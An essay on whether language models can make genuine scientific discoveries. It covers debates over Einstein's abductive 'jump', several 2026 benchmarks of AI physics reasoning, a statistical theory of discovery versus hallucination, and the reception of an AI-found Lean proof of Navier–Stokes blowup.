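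In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the strategy and management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a different version of the objection. They argue that people can hold a belief that goes against the available data and then produce the data that would support it. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning, and other eminent scientists agreed. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, worked on each, and flew in December 1903. Felin and Holweg think a language model trained on the writing of the time would have reproduced Kelvin's skepticism.

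A language model trained on the writing of the Wright brothers' time would probably have rejected heavier-than-air flight if someone had asked it for the expert view. But the Wrights were defying the experts more than the data. Everyone had seen birds, which are heavier than air, and Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glider flights before he died in a crash in 1896. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced less lift than the published figures implied, they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and found that a standard figure was wrong. A model limited to text could not have done this, though one connected to a wind tunnel might have. Persisting against the evidence is also not a virtue in itself, because inventors of perpetual motion machines do it too. Felin and Holweg need to explain how the Wrights could tell that their project was worth pursuing.

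### Einstein's jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed version of the objection. It starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. Sense experience lies at the bottom. A curved line jumps from it to a set of axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, which logic can't derive from experience. Logic then leads from the axioms down to particular statements, which the scientist compares with experience.

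Zahavy matches the parts of this diagram to three kinds of inference distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated them with beans:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so they are white.
- **Induction** generalises from cases and their results. These beans came from the bag and are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
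- **Abduction** infers a hypothesis that would explain a result. All the beans in the bag are white, and there are white beans on the table, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Abduction can also propose a new rule, which is the kind that matters for Einstein.

Zahavy asks whether induction could have produced general relativity. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that scientific discovery is a search for shorter descriptions of the data. Zahavy replies that the description could hardly be shortened, because Newton's theory of gravity already fitted the observations almost perfectly. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost no error to reduce. Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, but astronomers had attributed this to an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan.

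Deduction could not have supplied the axioms either, because it has to start from them. But Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly have done the rest if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions. It might even have avoided his worst mistake. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then abandoned them because they wrongly thought the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to reach the final version,

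$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{ik}R = -\kappa\,T_{ik},$$

in which the left side describes the curvature of space-time and the right side the matter and energy in it.

That leaves abduction. In Newton's theory, a body has a gravitational mass $m_g$, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and an inertial mass $m_i$, which determines how strongly it resists acceleration. If gravity has strength $g$, the body's acceleration $a$ is

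$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g.$$

All bodies fall at the same rate only if their inertial and gravitational masses are equal. Experiments had shown that they are, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why.

In 1907 Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. If she lets go of a lead ball and a cork, the floor rises to meet both at once, so they seem to fall together whatever they are made of. She couldn't tell from anything inside the box that she wasn't standing on a planet. Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity are the same thing over a small enough region, which means that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is not a coincidence.

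Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at general relativity by imagining how falling and accelerating would feel. He calls this manipulative abduction and says language models cannot do it because they have only words. He recommends simulated worlds in which an AI system can act and see what happens, for instance by cutting a lift's cable.

### What Einstein had to work with

Zahavy underrates the data. Two apparently different masses were equal in every substance anyone had tested. That is a very large regularity, and replacing two quantities with one is a good example of compression. He answers a version of this reply by arguing that Einstein's route first added a great deal of complexity, whereas a system optimized for short descriptions would have settled for Vulcan. But people settled for Vulcan as well, and for a good reason. Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed Vulcan, had already inferred the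 existence of another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be.

Whether Newton's error was close to zero also depends on how one measures it. The unexplained part of Mercury's motion was 43 seconds of arc per century. That is about one part in 12 million of the distance Mercury travels round the Sun in that time, but over 7 per cent of the slow turning of its orbit. In December 1907 Einstein told his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain the discrepancy. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that his theory at the time gave only 18 seconds, which he later listed among his reasons for abandoning it. His equations of November 1915 gave the right answer. Mercury's motion helped Einstein choose between theories, though it did not give him the idea of the falling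 man.

Einstein also owed a great deal to other people. James Clerk Maxwell's work on electricity and magnetism gave him the model of a field theory. Ernst Mach had questioned whether unaccelerated motion deserved its special status in physics, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry. Grossmann led him to the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854. By autumn 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert was so close to the equations of general relativity that he and Einstein were racing to find them, as in other cases of simultaneous discovery.

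These debts show that general relativity, like most patented inventions, was largely a recombination. They do not explain how Einstein chose what to combine, since many other physicists had read Maxwell and Mach and knew that all bodies fall alike. Zahavy can therefore accept the debts and still say that language models lack something. But what they lack then seems to be good judgement about which combinations to pursue, and it is less obvious that this judgement has to come from outside statistical learning.

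The claim that the jump requires a body is weaker. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report a reply to Zahavy that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. He started from special relativity and quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of a particle. He didn't need Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, although he already knew which equations he was trying to reach.

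Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation of frequency $\nu$ only in units of

$$E = h\nu,$$

where $h$ is a constant. That step seems to owe nothing to bodily sensation. They go on to argue that Planck had no data to compress, and that he acted because classical physics predicted an infinite amount of radiation, an error too costly to live with. From this they conclude that machines will make such jumps only when their errors have a physical cost. The history doesn't fit. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that matched new measurements from Berlin, and only afterwards looked for assumptions that would produce it. The infinite prediction became famous as the "ultraviolet catastrophe" about a decade later. Planck is still a good example of a jump without a body, but he is a poor one for their theory of costly errors.

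Zahavy's position may also have narrowed. In his January paper he says that language models lack abduction altogether, but according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a language model has done well on a test that the January paper says requires an abductive leap. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had scored 97.5 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, which give two to five examples of a hidden rule. The claim about manipulative abduction is much harder to test, because it depends on what Einstein was thinking in 1907, and we know about his happiest thought mainly from what he wrote years later.

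### Three kinds of discovery

Another approach is to look at what AI has discovered so far. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) divides discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The table gives some of its examples.

| | A: new solution or capability | B: new equation or law | C: new mathematical framework or principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Transistors, antennas | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model | Calculus, field theory |
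| AI | Predicting weather and the shapes of proteins | A formula for the concentration of dark matter | None |

General relativity belongs in category C. Karl Schwarzschild's solution to its equations is technically closer to category A, yet it turned out to describe black holes, so a discovery's category does not measure its importance.

Shalyt and colleagues leave open the possibility that machines are capable of category C. They see no sign of a fundamental limit on AI creativity, and cite AlphaGo's move 37 and recent results in mathematics. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the difficulty is judging which strange idea deserves ten years of work. Physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little text to learn it from. Training on human ratings may make the problem worse by pushing models towards what most people in a field already think. Researchers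 have also put much of their effort into systems that are built to predict the weather or protein shapes rather than to state principles.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that none of the fourteen automated discovery systems it surveyed could turn a theory that fits the data into one that fits equally well but assumes less. Einstein did this in 1905 when he kept Hendrik Lorentz's equations and dropped the ether, the medium thought to carry light waves.

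The absence of AI from category C is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all physicists, including many who understand relativity perfectly well, have nothing in category C either. We would expect even a machine as good as an excellent physics professor to have produced nothing there after a few years. It can also take a long time to see which category a discovery belongs in. In October 1900, Planck's formula looked like an ordinary example of category B. The table does show, however, that nobody can yet point to a machine that has done what Einstein did.

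### Withholding the answer

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as giving an AI system only what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The idea is attractive because it addresses contamination by keeping the theory out of the training data. Shalyt and colleagues mention a recent attempt, called "Machina Mirabilis", but do not report the result.

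The test's 1911 cut-off makes it a poor way to settle the argument with Zahavy. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so training data that included everything before 1911 would already contain that jump. The model would only have to do the part that Zahavy already thinks a language model could do. To test the jump itself, researchers would have to end the training data before Einstein's 1907 article and remove later editions and misdated books that mention the idea.

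Failure would be hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the model might fail because it had learned too little physics. Thousands of physicists had access to the same knowledge and did not find the theory either. Success would be much more informative, as long as the researchers' questions had not steered the model towards the answer.

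*Null Controls* disguises the history instead of removing it, which takes fewer resources. The researchers gave a language model with 20 billion parameters two rival accounts of the same findings, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether, and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted them. They used three historical episodes and two invented ones, with twelve attempts at each. The "named" condition kept the real terms. The "anonymised" condition replaced every name, and the last condition also removed the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

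| Episode | Named | Anonymised | Anonymised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 attempts | 87% | 48% | 53% |

*Null Controls* interprets the fall from 87 to 48 per cent as a sign that the model was remembering rather than judging, but claims this only for these five episodes. The disguise did not hide relativity, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the letters stand for.

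Recall can't fully explain the results, though it is a natural explanation for the quasicrystals. The model also fell from 83 to 25 per cent on the invented episodes, which had no history to recall. Meaningful names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what the quantities were. The overall figure of 48 per cent is a little misleading, because without relativity the model was right in 17 of 48 anonymised attempts, or 35 per cent. On some episodes, then, it was leaning towards the wrong answer rather than guessing. The twelve attempts at an episode also can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

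Even if this small model was only remembering, that would not show that language models in general can only remember. GPT-4 did far better than some older models when the task was to do a job without the usual tool. A larger model might also do much better on the anonymised episodes, and researchers could test this. The result also doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody gave physicists the test. A physicist who had to choose between two theories with every term replaced by a meaningless label might struggle too. Even a high score would not have shown that the model could make Einstein's jump, because choosing between two finished theories is a different task from inventing one.

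### The laws of invented worlds

Zhang avoids the problem of remembered history by making up the physics. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds. In the easiest, force determines a body's speed rather than its acceleration, so $F = mv$ replaces Newton's $F = ma$. The next follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody is pushing it. In the hardest, "Decay World", every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent per second.

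The models never saw these laws. They read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, such as that a block moves at its full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. They had to find rules that explained the observations, state them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and look for mistakes in their own work. Zhang also banned words such as "inertia" and "energy", to keep ordinary physics out. Each model had five attempts at each world, and any failure in the first three steps failed the whole attempt. For the first two worlds, the set of rules also had to be well organised.

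| Model | $F = mv$ | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The scoring was strict. GPT-5.5 found the right rules for the $F = mv$ world and applied them correctly in all five attempts, but failed three because its list was repetitive or badly organised. If we count only the physics, the three models together passed 9 of 15 attempts in that world instead of 6. Mentioning a forbidden idea counted as an error even when the model did so only to reject it. Zhang reports no human scores, and physics students might also struggle to describe falling bodies without the vocabulary they have been taught.

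Still, the failures in Decay World are revealing. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. None had the wrong direction. Zhang found that the models often slipped back into ordinary physics by assuming that some hidden energy was decaying. Suppose a spring swings 10 cm to each side. If the swing itself shrinks by 1 per cent per second, after 100 seconds it will be

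$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7\text{ cm}.$$

But the energy of a spring depends on the square of its swing. If the energy shrank by 1 per cent per second, the swing would still be

$$10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1\text{ cm}.$$

A model that makes this mistake has understood that things decay in this world but has calculated as if it were still in ours. The models were also poor at finding their own errors, reporting none in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

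The results count against the strongest form of the objection. The models had seen $F = ma$ many times, yet two of them could often find a different law that fitted the observations they had read. But those observations were chosen to point to the law, which makes the task much easier than Einstein's.

Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, tested a step closer to the one Zahavy describes. They gave models a formal system of rules and a second system that might be an altered copy, then asked whether any rules had changed and, if so, which ones. The models often noticed a change but had trouble identifying its cause, particularly when several changes affected one another. Zahavy predicts this kind of gap, since he thinks a model could spot a contradiction in physics without being able to find the axiom that would remove it. But people can't physically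 feel the rules of a formal system the way they can feel themselves fall, so if models are weak at abduction here too, the lack of a body is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Facts seen only once

The remaining argument turns the objection around and asks how much discovery statistical learning should lead us to expect. It relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 150 of them are of species that she has seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that her next sighting will be of a species she has never seen is

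$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{species seen exactly once}}{\text{number of sightings}} = \frac{150}{1000} = 0.15.$$

If we set aside any one of the 1,000 sightings, its species is missing from the other 999 only if that sighting is one of the 150. The next sighting should therefore be of a new species about 15% of the time. The estimate gives no information about what the unseen species look like.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models in 2024, with facts in place of birds. They assumed that:

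- each document in the training data contains one statement;
- the training data contain only true statements;
- false statements vastly outnumber true ones;
- every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to groups of statements roughly match how often such statements occur. Such a model has to leave some probability for statements it has never seen, about as much as the Good–Turing estimate gives. Since almost all unseen statements are false, the model will sometimes make things up.

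Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that these assumptions also make discovery practically impossible, because they leave a model no way to tell a promising new statement from a silly one. They keep the first three assumptions and change the last. Between what is known and what is plainly absurd, they suppose, lies a frontier of candidates, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When a model's statements come from this frontier, the expected balance of discoveries and falsehoods satisfies

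$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{falsehoods}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If every candidate has a one in five chance of being true, the model will make four false claims for each discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the probability that the model gives to discoveries. For $N$ training documents, and with confidence $1-\delta$, it is

$$\beta\left(\hat\mu + \text{calibration error} + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

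This also assumes that the groups used to measure calibration do not mix frontier candidates with statements the model has already seen. If $\hat\mu = 0.15$, $N = 1{,}000$, calibration is perfect and no candidate is more than 50 per cent likely to be true, the ceiling is about 0.13 with 95 per cent confidence. There is also a proven floor, but with so few documents it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

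They tested the idea on two open models with 20 and 12 billion parameters. One task was to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training examples came from a database as it stood in November 2024, and the correct answers first appeared in a later version. The researchers varied how many of the training examples had a set of chemical elements that occurred only once. With more of these examples, the models got more new materials exactly right, and the same happened when the task was to propose changes to DNA sequences. In a separate check on the 20-billion-parameter model, a higher share of these examples also went with more false proposals. A wider variety of examples doesn't seem to explain the effect, because the effect remained when they held the number of different sets constant. But it disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three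 or five times, which made its probabilities less accurate.

This is good evidence that a statistical learner can go beyond its data, at least to a new material whose properties someone has already specified. The theory is harder to apply to science as a whole. A scientific article contains many statements, some of them wrong, and a model's training data include both Aristotle and the people who refuted him. Developers also train models on ratings and checked answers, which does not necessarily keep them calibrated. The theory also takes the frontier as given. If nothing in the physics of 1907 made curved space-time look more likely than countless other strange ideas, it lay outside the frontier, and the theory doesn't explain how anyone could have found it.

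Human scientists also face a trade-off between making discoveries and proposing falsehoods. Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and later did the same for Mercury. Only telescope observations could show that the first planet, Neptune, was real and the second, Vulcan, was not.

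## A test case in mathematics: the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof

Le Verrier's calculations predicted two planets, and it took telescopes to find out which one existed. Mathematicians can sometimes check a discovery by writing its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof for the famous Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI model had found, if the result held up. Few mathematicians think the result is wrong, but mathematicians disagree about how much of it was new and whether anyone learned anything from it.

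### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. If $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure and $f$ an outside force such as gravity, the main equation is

$$\underbrace{\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u}_{\text{acceleration}} + \underbrace{\nabla p}_{\text{pressure}} - \underbrace{\Delta u}_{\text{viscosity}} = f.$$

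Viscosity is the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly, and it tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Nobody knew whether it always prevents a blowup, in which a fluid that starts off moving smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

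According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, an unreleased model found a blowup. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. Roughly, when the region's width and length fall to a tenth, its speed rises tenfold. Each drop of fluid then has 100 times the energy, but the region has a thousandth of the volume, so its total energy falls to a tenth.

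The hard part is keeping the force $f$ from becoming infinite, which the problem forbids. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force needed to balance the equation, but that force would normally become infinite too. Lei and Ren (2026) explain how the proof avoids this in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and its sequel, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The vortex alone leaves an imbalance that grows without limit, so the proof adds small, rapid oscillations, which the vortex's motion first amplifies and viscosity then damps. On average, they carry just enough momentum to cancel the imbalance. The oscillations also introduce smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

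The group that found the proof consisted of about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored version of the internet. OpenAI says they found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

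OpenAI's staff steered this work at several points. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to find a blowup. When some agents solved an easier version without viscosity, the staff moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

### Whether the proof is right

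Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that the Lean code had compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said the community seemed to agree that the result was correct.

The Lean check applies to the theorem and does not automatically cover the 166-page manuscript that OpenAI published with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a school-level example. They gave Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 when $x = 0$, although the expression itself is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but Astra returned a correct proof using the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the Lean proof compiled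 even though the argument it was supposed to check was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files. One estimate in the manuscript is stronger than the one proved in the Lean code. Elsewhere, the code proves a different estimate from the manuscript's, by a different argument. They say that readers must check the manuscript as they would any other paper, but they do not say that it is wrong.

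Lei and Ren posted the first part of their account of the proof in September and the second in November. The full account is more than 280 pages, longer than the original, and Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work a major advance in it. The Clay Institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years before it considers awarding the prize, so it could not have awarded it by December 2026. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. By that December, the theorem had been checked by computer and broadly accepted, but the written argument had been public for only three months.

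Another complaint is that the proof answers the wrong question. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most researchers wanted a blowup with no outside force. The official statement of the problem allows a force, so the proof qualifies, but the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Later in September, three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

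### Whose ideas they were

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years using the force to build blowups, while most others ignored it. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before the announcement. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, used language models to explore the possibilities. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They released the result on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

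The next table is based on Lei and Ren's comparison of these results. A smoother force or more viscosity makes a blowup harder to construct.

| Found by | Viscosity | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng | Much weakened | Only partly smooth |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | None | Smooth |
| OpenAI's agents | None | None |
| OpenAI's agents | Full | Smooth |

Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI had been tipped off about the approach he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and learned only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before they released it, or that anyone accessed user data to solve the problem. But it says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use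 of its products helped improve its models.

The public evidence does not settle this. The suspicion has some basis, because the forced version was an unusual choice. But OpenAI says it assigned every version of the problem, and anyone could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

Critics also call the proof derivative in a more ordinary sense. The mathematician Benjamin Antieau says, in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), that the AI followed an approach people had developed over many years. He is right about the strategy of using a force, but the mechanism looks different. According to Lei and Ren, the constructions in the earlier programme amplify finer and finer layers of oscillation, each using the flow built so far. OpenAI's proof starts with a collapsing vortex and uses oscillations to supply its missing momentum. That idea also has precedents,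 including older work on waves in shearing flows and a technique called convex integration, in which rapid oscillations produce a chosen average effect. On this comparison, the proof is a new combination of known ideas.

If "derivative" means building on other people's published ideas, it applies to Buckmaster and Alpöge as well as to the agents. It could also mean that someone else chose the problem, which is true of the agents but not of Buckmaster, who decided for himself to take up the Spanish programme. But this is a difference in initiative rather than understanding, since a bored pupil who solves a problem because her teacher told her to can still understand it.

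A third meaning is that the work may contain borrowings nobody can trace. People also forget where they heard things, but the problem is worse with models. We can ask Buckmaster what he has read, but outsiders cannot search the model's training data. The model's borrowings are therefore harder to check, though not necessarily greater. The least derivative step may have been Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's decision to concentrate on the force, a decision made by neither the agents nor the later researchers.

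### A proof that is hard to learn from

James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper was not written for humans and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. Terence Tao of UCLA wrote that the problem had been solved but that "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located" had been lost. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told The Straits Times that AI was still not making "leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". He seems to mean something like Boden's transformational creativity, which very few human proofs show either.

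The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof that help to make sense of Maynard's complaint. A logical proof, such as the Lean code, can be checked mechanically without being understood. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to one another, connect with what they already know and use again. Nobody used to be able to produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI has made that possible. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both kinds of proof, and that in September OpenAI had clearly supplied only a logical proof, which they call an answer.

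They do not treat logical proof as inferior. The American mathematician William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces, but other mathematicians complained that his incomplete proofs made it an obstacle for those who came after him.

But intelligibility depends on the reader and can change. The proof that √2 is irrational is intelligible to Wendy and not yet to Mei, although both can write out the same lines. Lei and Ren say that they added no original mathematics beyond a simpler model of one part of the vortex. If so, OpenAI's manuscript already contained the ideas they explain but presented them badly. De Toffoli and Duede had allowed for this possibility.

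Other mathematicians have already used the result. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start with any smooth flow, bring the fluid to rest in one small region and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup there. They use this to show that forces that cause blowups lie close, by one measure of distance, to forces that do not. This is limited evidence that the proof is intelligible, because the method seems to need only the fact that such a blowup exists. Lei and Ren, by contrast, had to follow the argument itself, and they simplified some of its steps.

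### What the system could do with its proof

Whether readers learned anything from the manuscript does not settle whether the system that wrote it understood anything. An expert can understand a subject and still write about it badly. Buckmaster told NPR that his own papers with Alpöge were not well written either, and nobody concludes from this that he does not understand fluids.

On Hills's account, bad writing is still some evidence against understanding, since someone who understands a proof can explain it in their own words. Gómez-Serrano's point about important and routine steps is the best evidence of this kind. But OpenAI does not report asking the model for an explanation for human readers, so the manuscript may show only what the model produced when nobody asked for one.

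Other evidence points towards understanding. The agents apparently recognised that they had a proof before Astra spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, so they were not just generating arguments at random until a checker accepted one. However, they could run code and may have tested parts of the argument in Lean along the way, which would weaken this evidence. They also used ideas outside the setting in which they had found them. Agents working on Navier–Stokes received the solution to the Euler problem, which had neither viscosity nor a force, and one group went on to solve a problem that had both. But OpenAI's staff chose to pass the solution on, and OpenAI does not say how much of it remains in the final proof.

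The Lean files show that Astra can vary an argument. Where its code departs from the manuscript, Astra may have understood the purpose of a step and found another way to achieve it, or it may have tried alternatives until one compiled. Bastounis and colleagues later asked Astra to look for mismatches in one lemma. In under four minutes, it found the weaker estimate and traced it to the different infinite sums used in the two versions. Astra explained this technical point well, although the researchers had told it where to look. The explanation is evidence about Astra, but a different model found the proof.

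A better test would be to ask that model for a two-page summary that separates the main idea from the routine work, and then to change the problem. Mathematicians have long known that a smoothly forced fluid cannot blow up in two dimensions, so the argument must fail somewhere in that case. A system that understands its proof should be able to say where, just as Wendy can say why hers works for 3 and fails for 4. It should also be able to explain what goes wrong in the argument when the force is removed. Outsiders cannot ask these questions while OpenAI keeps the model private.

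It is also unclear who should answer these questions. Ten thousand agents shared the work, and perhaps none of them ever had the whole proof in view. If so, a defender would have to credit the understanding to the group, as the systems reply credits it to Searle's whole room. The case would be simpler if a single new copy of the model could read the manuscript and answer the questions.

### Telling a new proof from a remembered one

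Nobody had published a Navier–Stokes blowup with full viscosity and a smooth force, so the model can't have memorised one from the literature. Memorisation is harder to rule out for less famous problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, quickly objected. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

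The study of 700 Erdős problems that Gilestro praises took more care over this. Its Gemini-based system made progress on 13 problems that the site listed as open. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, while the system's results on the other five seemed new. The researchers still worried about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without any sign of doing so. Signs of retrieval in the system's written reasoning would have been good evidence of copying, but finding none is weaker evidence of originality, because a model's written steps can omit what produced its answer, as Claude's account of carrying the one did.

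Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about AI discoveries often fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to disproof. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a finding is new, or repeat the work, because developers keep updating the models. Developers also leave out transcripts that would show how much people contributed, and seldom report failed attempts.

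Bloom refuted the claim of novelty about GPT-5 by pointing to published papers, so "cannot be refuted" is too strong for such claims. They are easy to refute once someone finds an earlier proof, but very hard to confirm otherwise. Mossel's complaint about transcripts is stronger, and it applies to Navier–Stokes even though he wrote in January. The Lean code lets anyone check that the theorem is true, but without the prompts and messages, nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the agents did by themselves.

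### Seven hundred more manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. They include claimed solutions to many prominent problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also released some summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used, but not the prompts. These disclosures provide part of what Mossel wants.

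OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the unformalised ones and wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Opinions of the writing vary widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw gave better credit to other authors.

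Some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions in the collection, because the questions are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. They suggest that the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has at least some of the initiative that the Navier–Stokes agents did not need.

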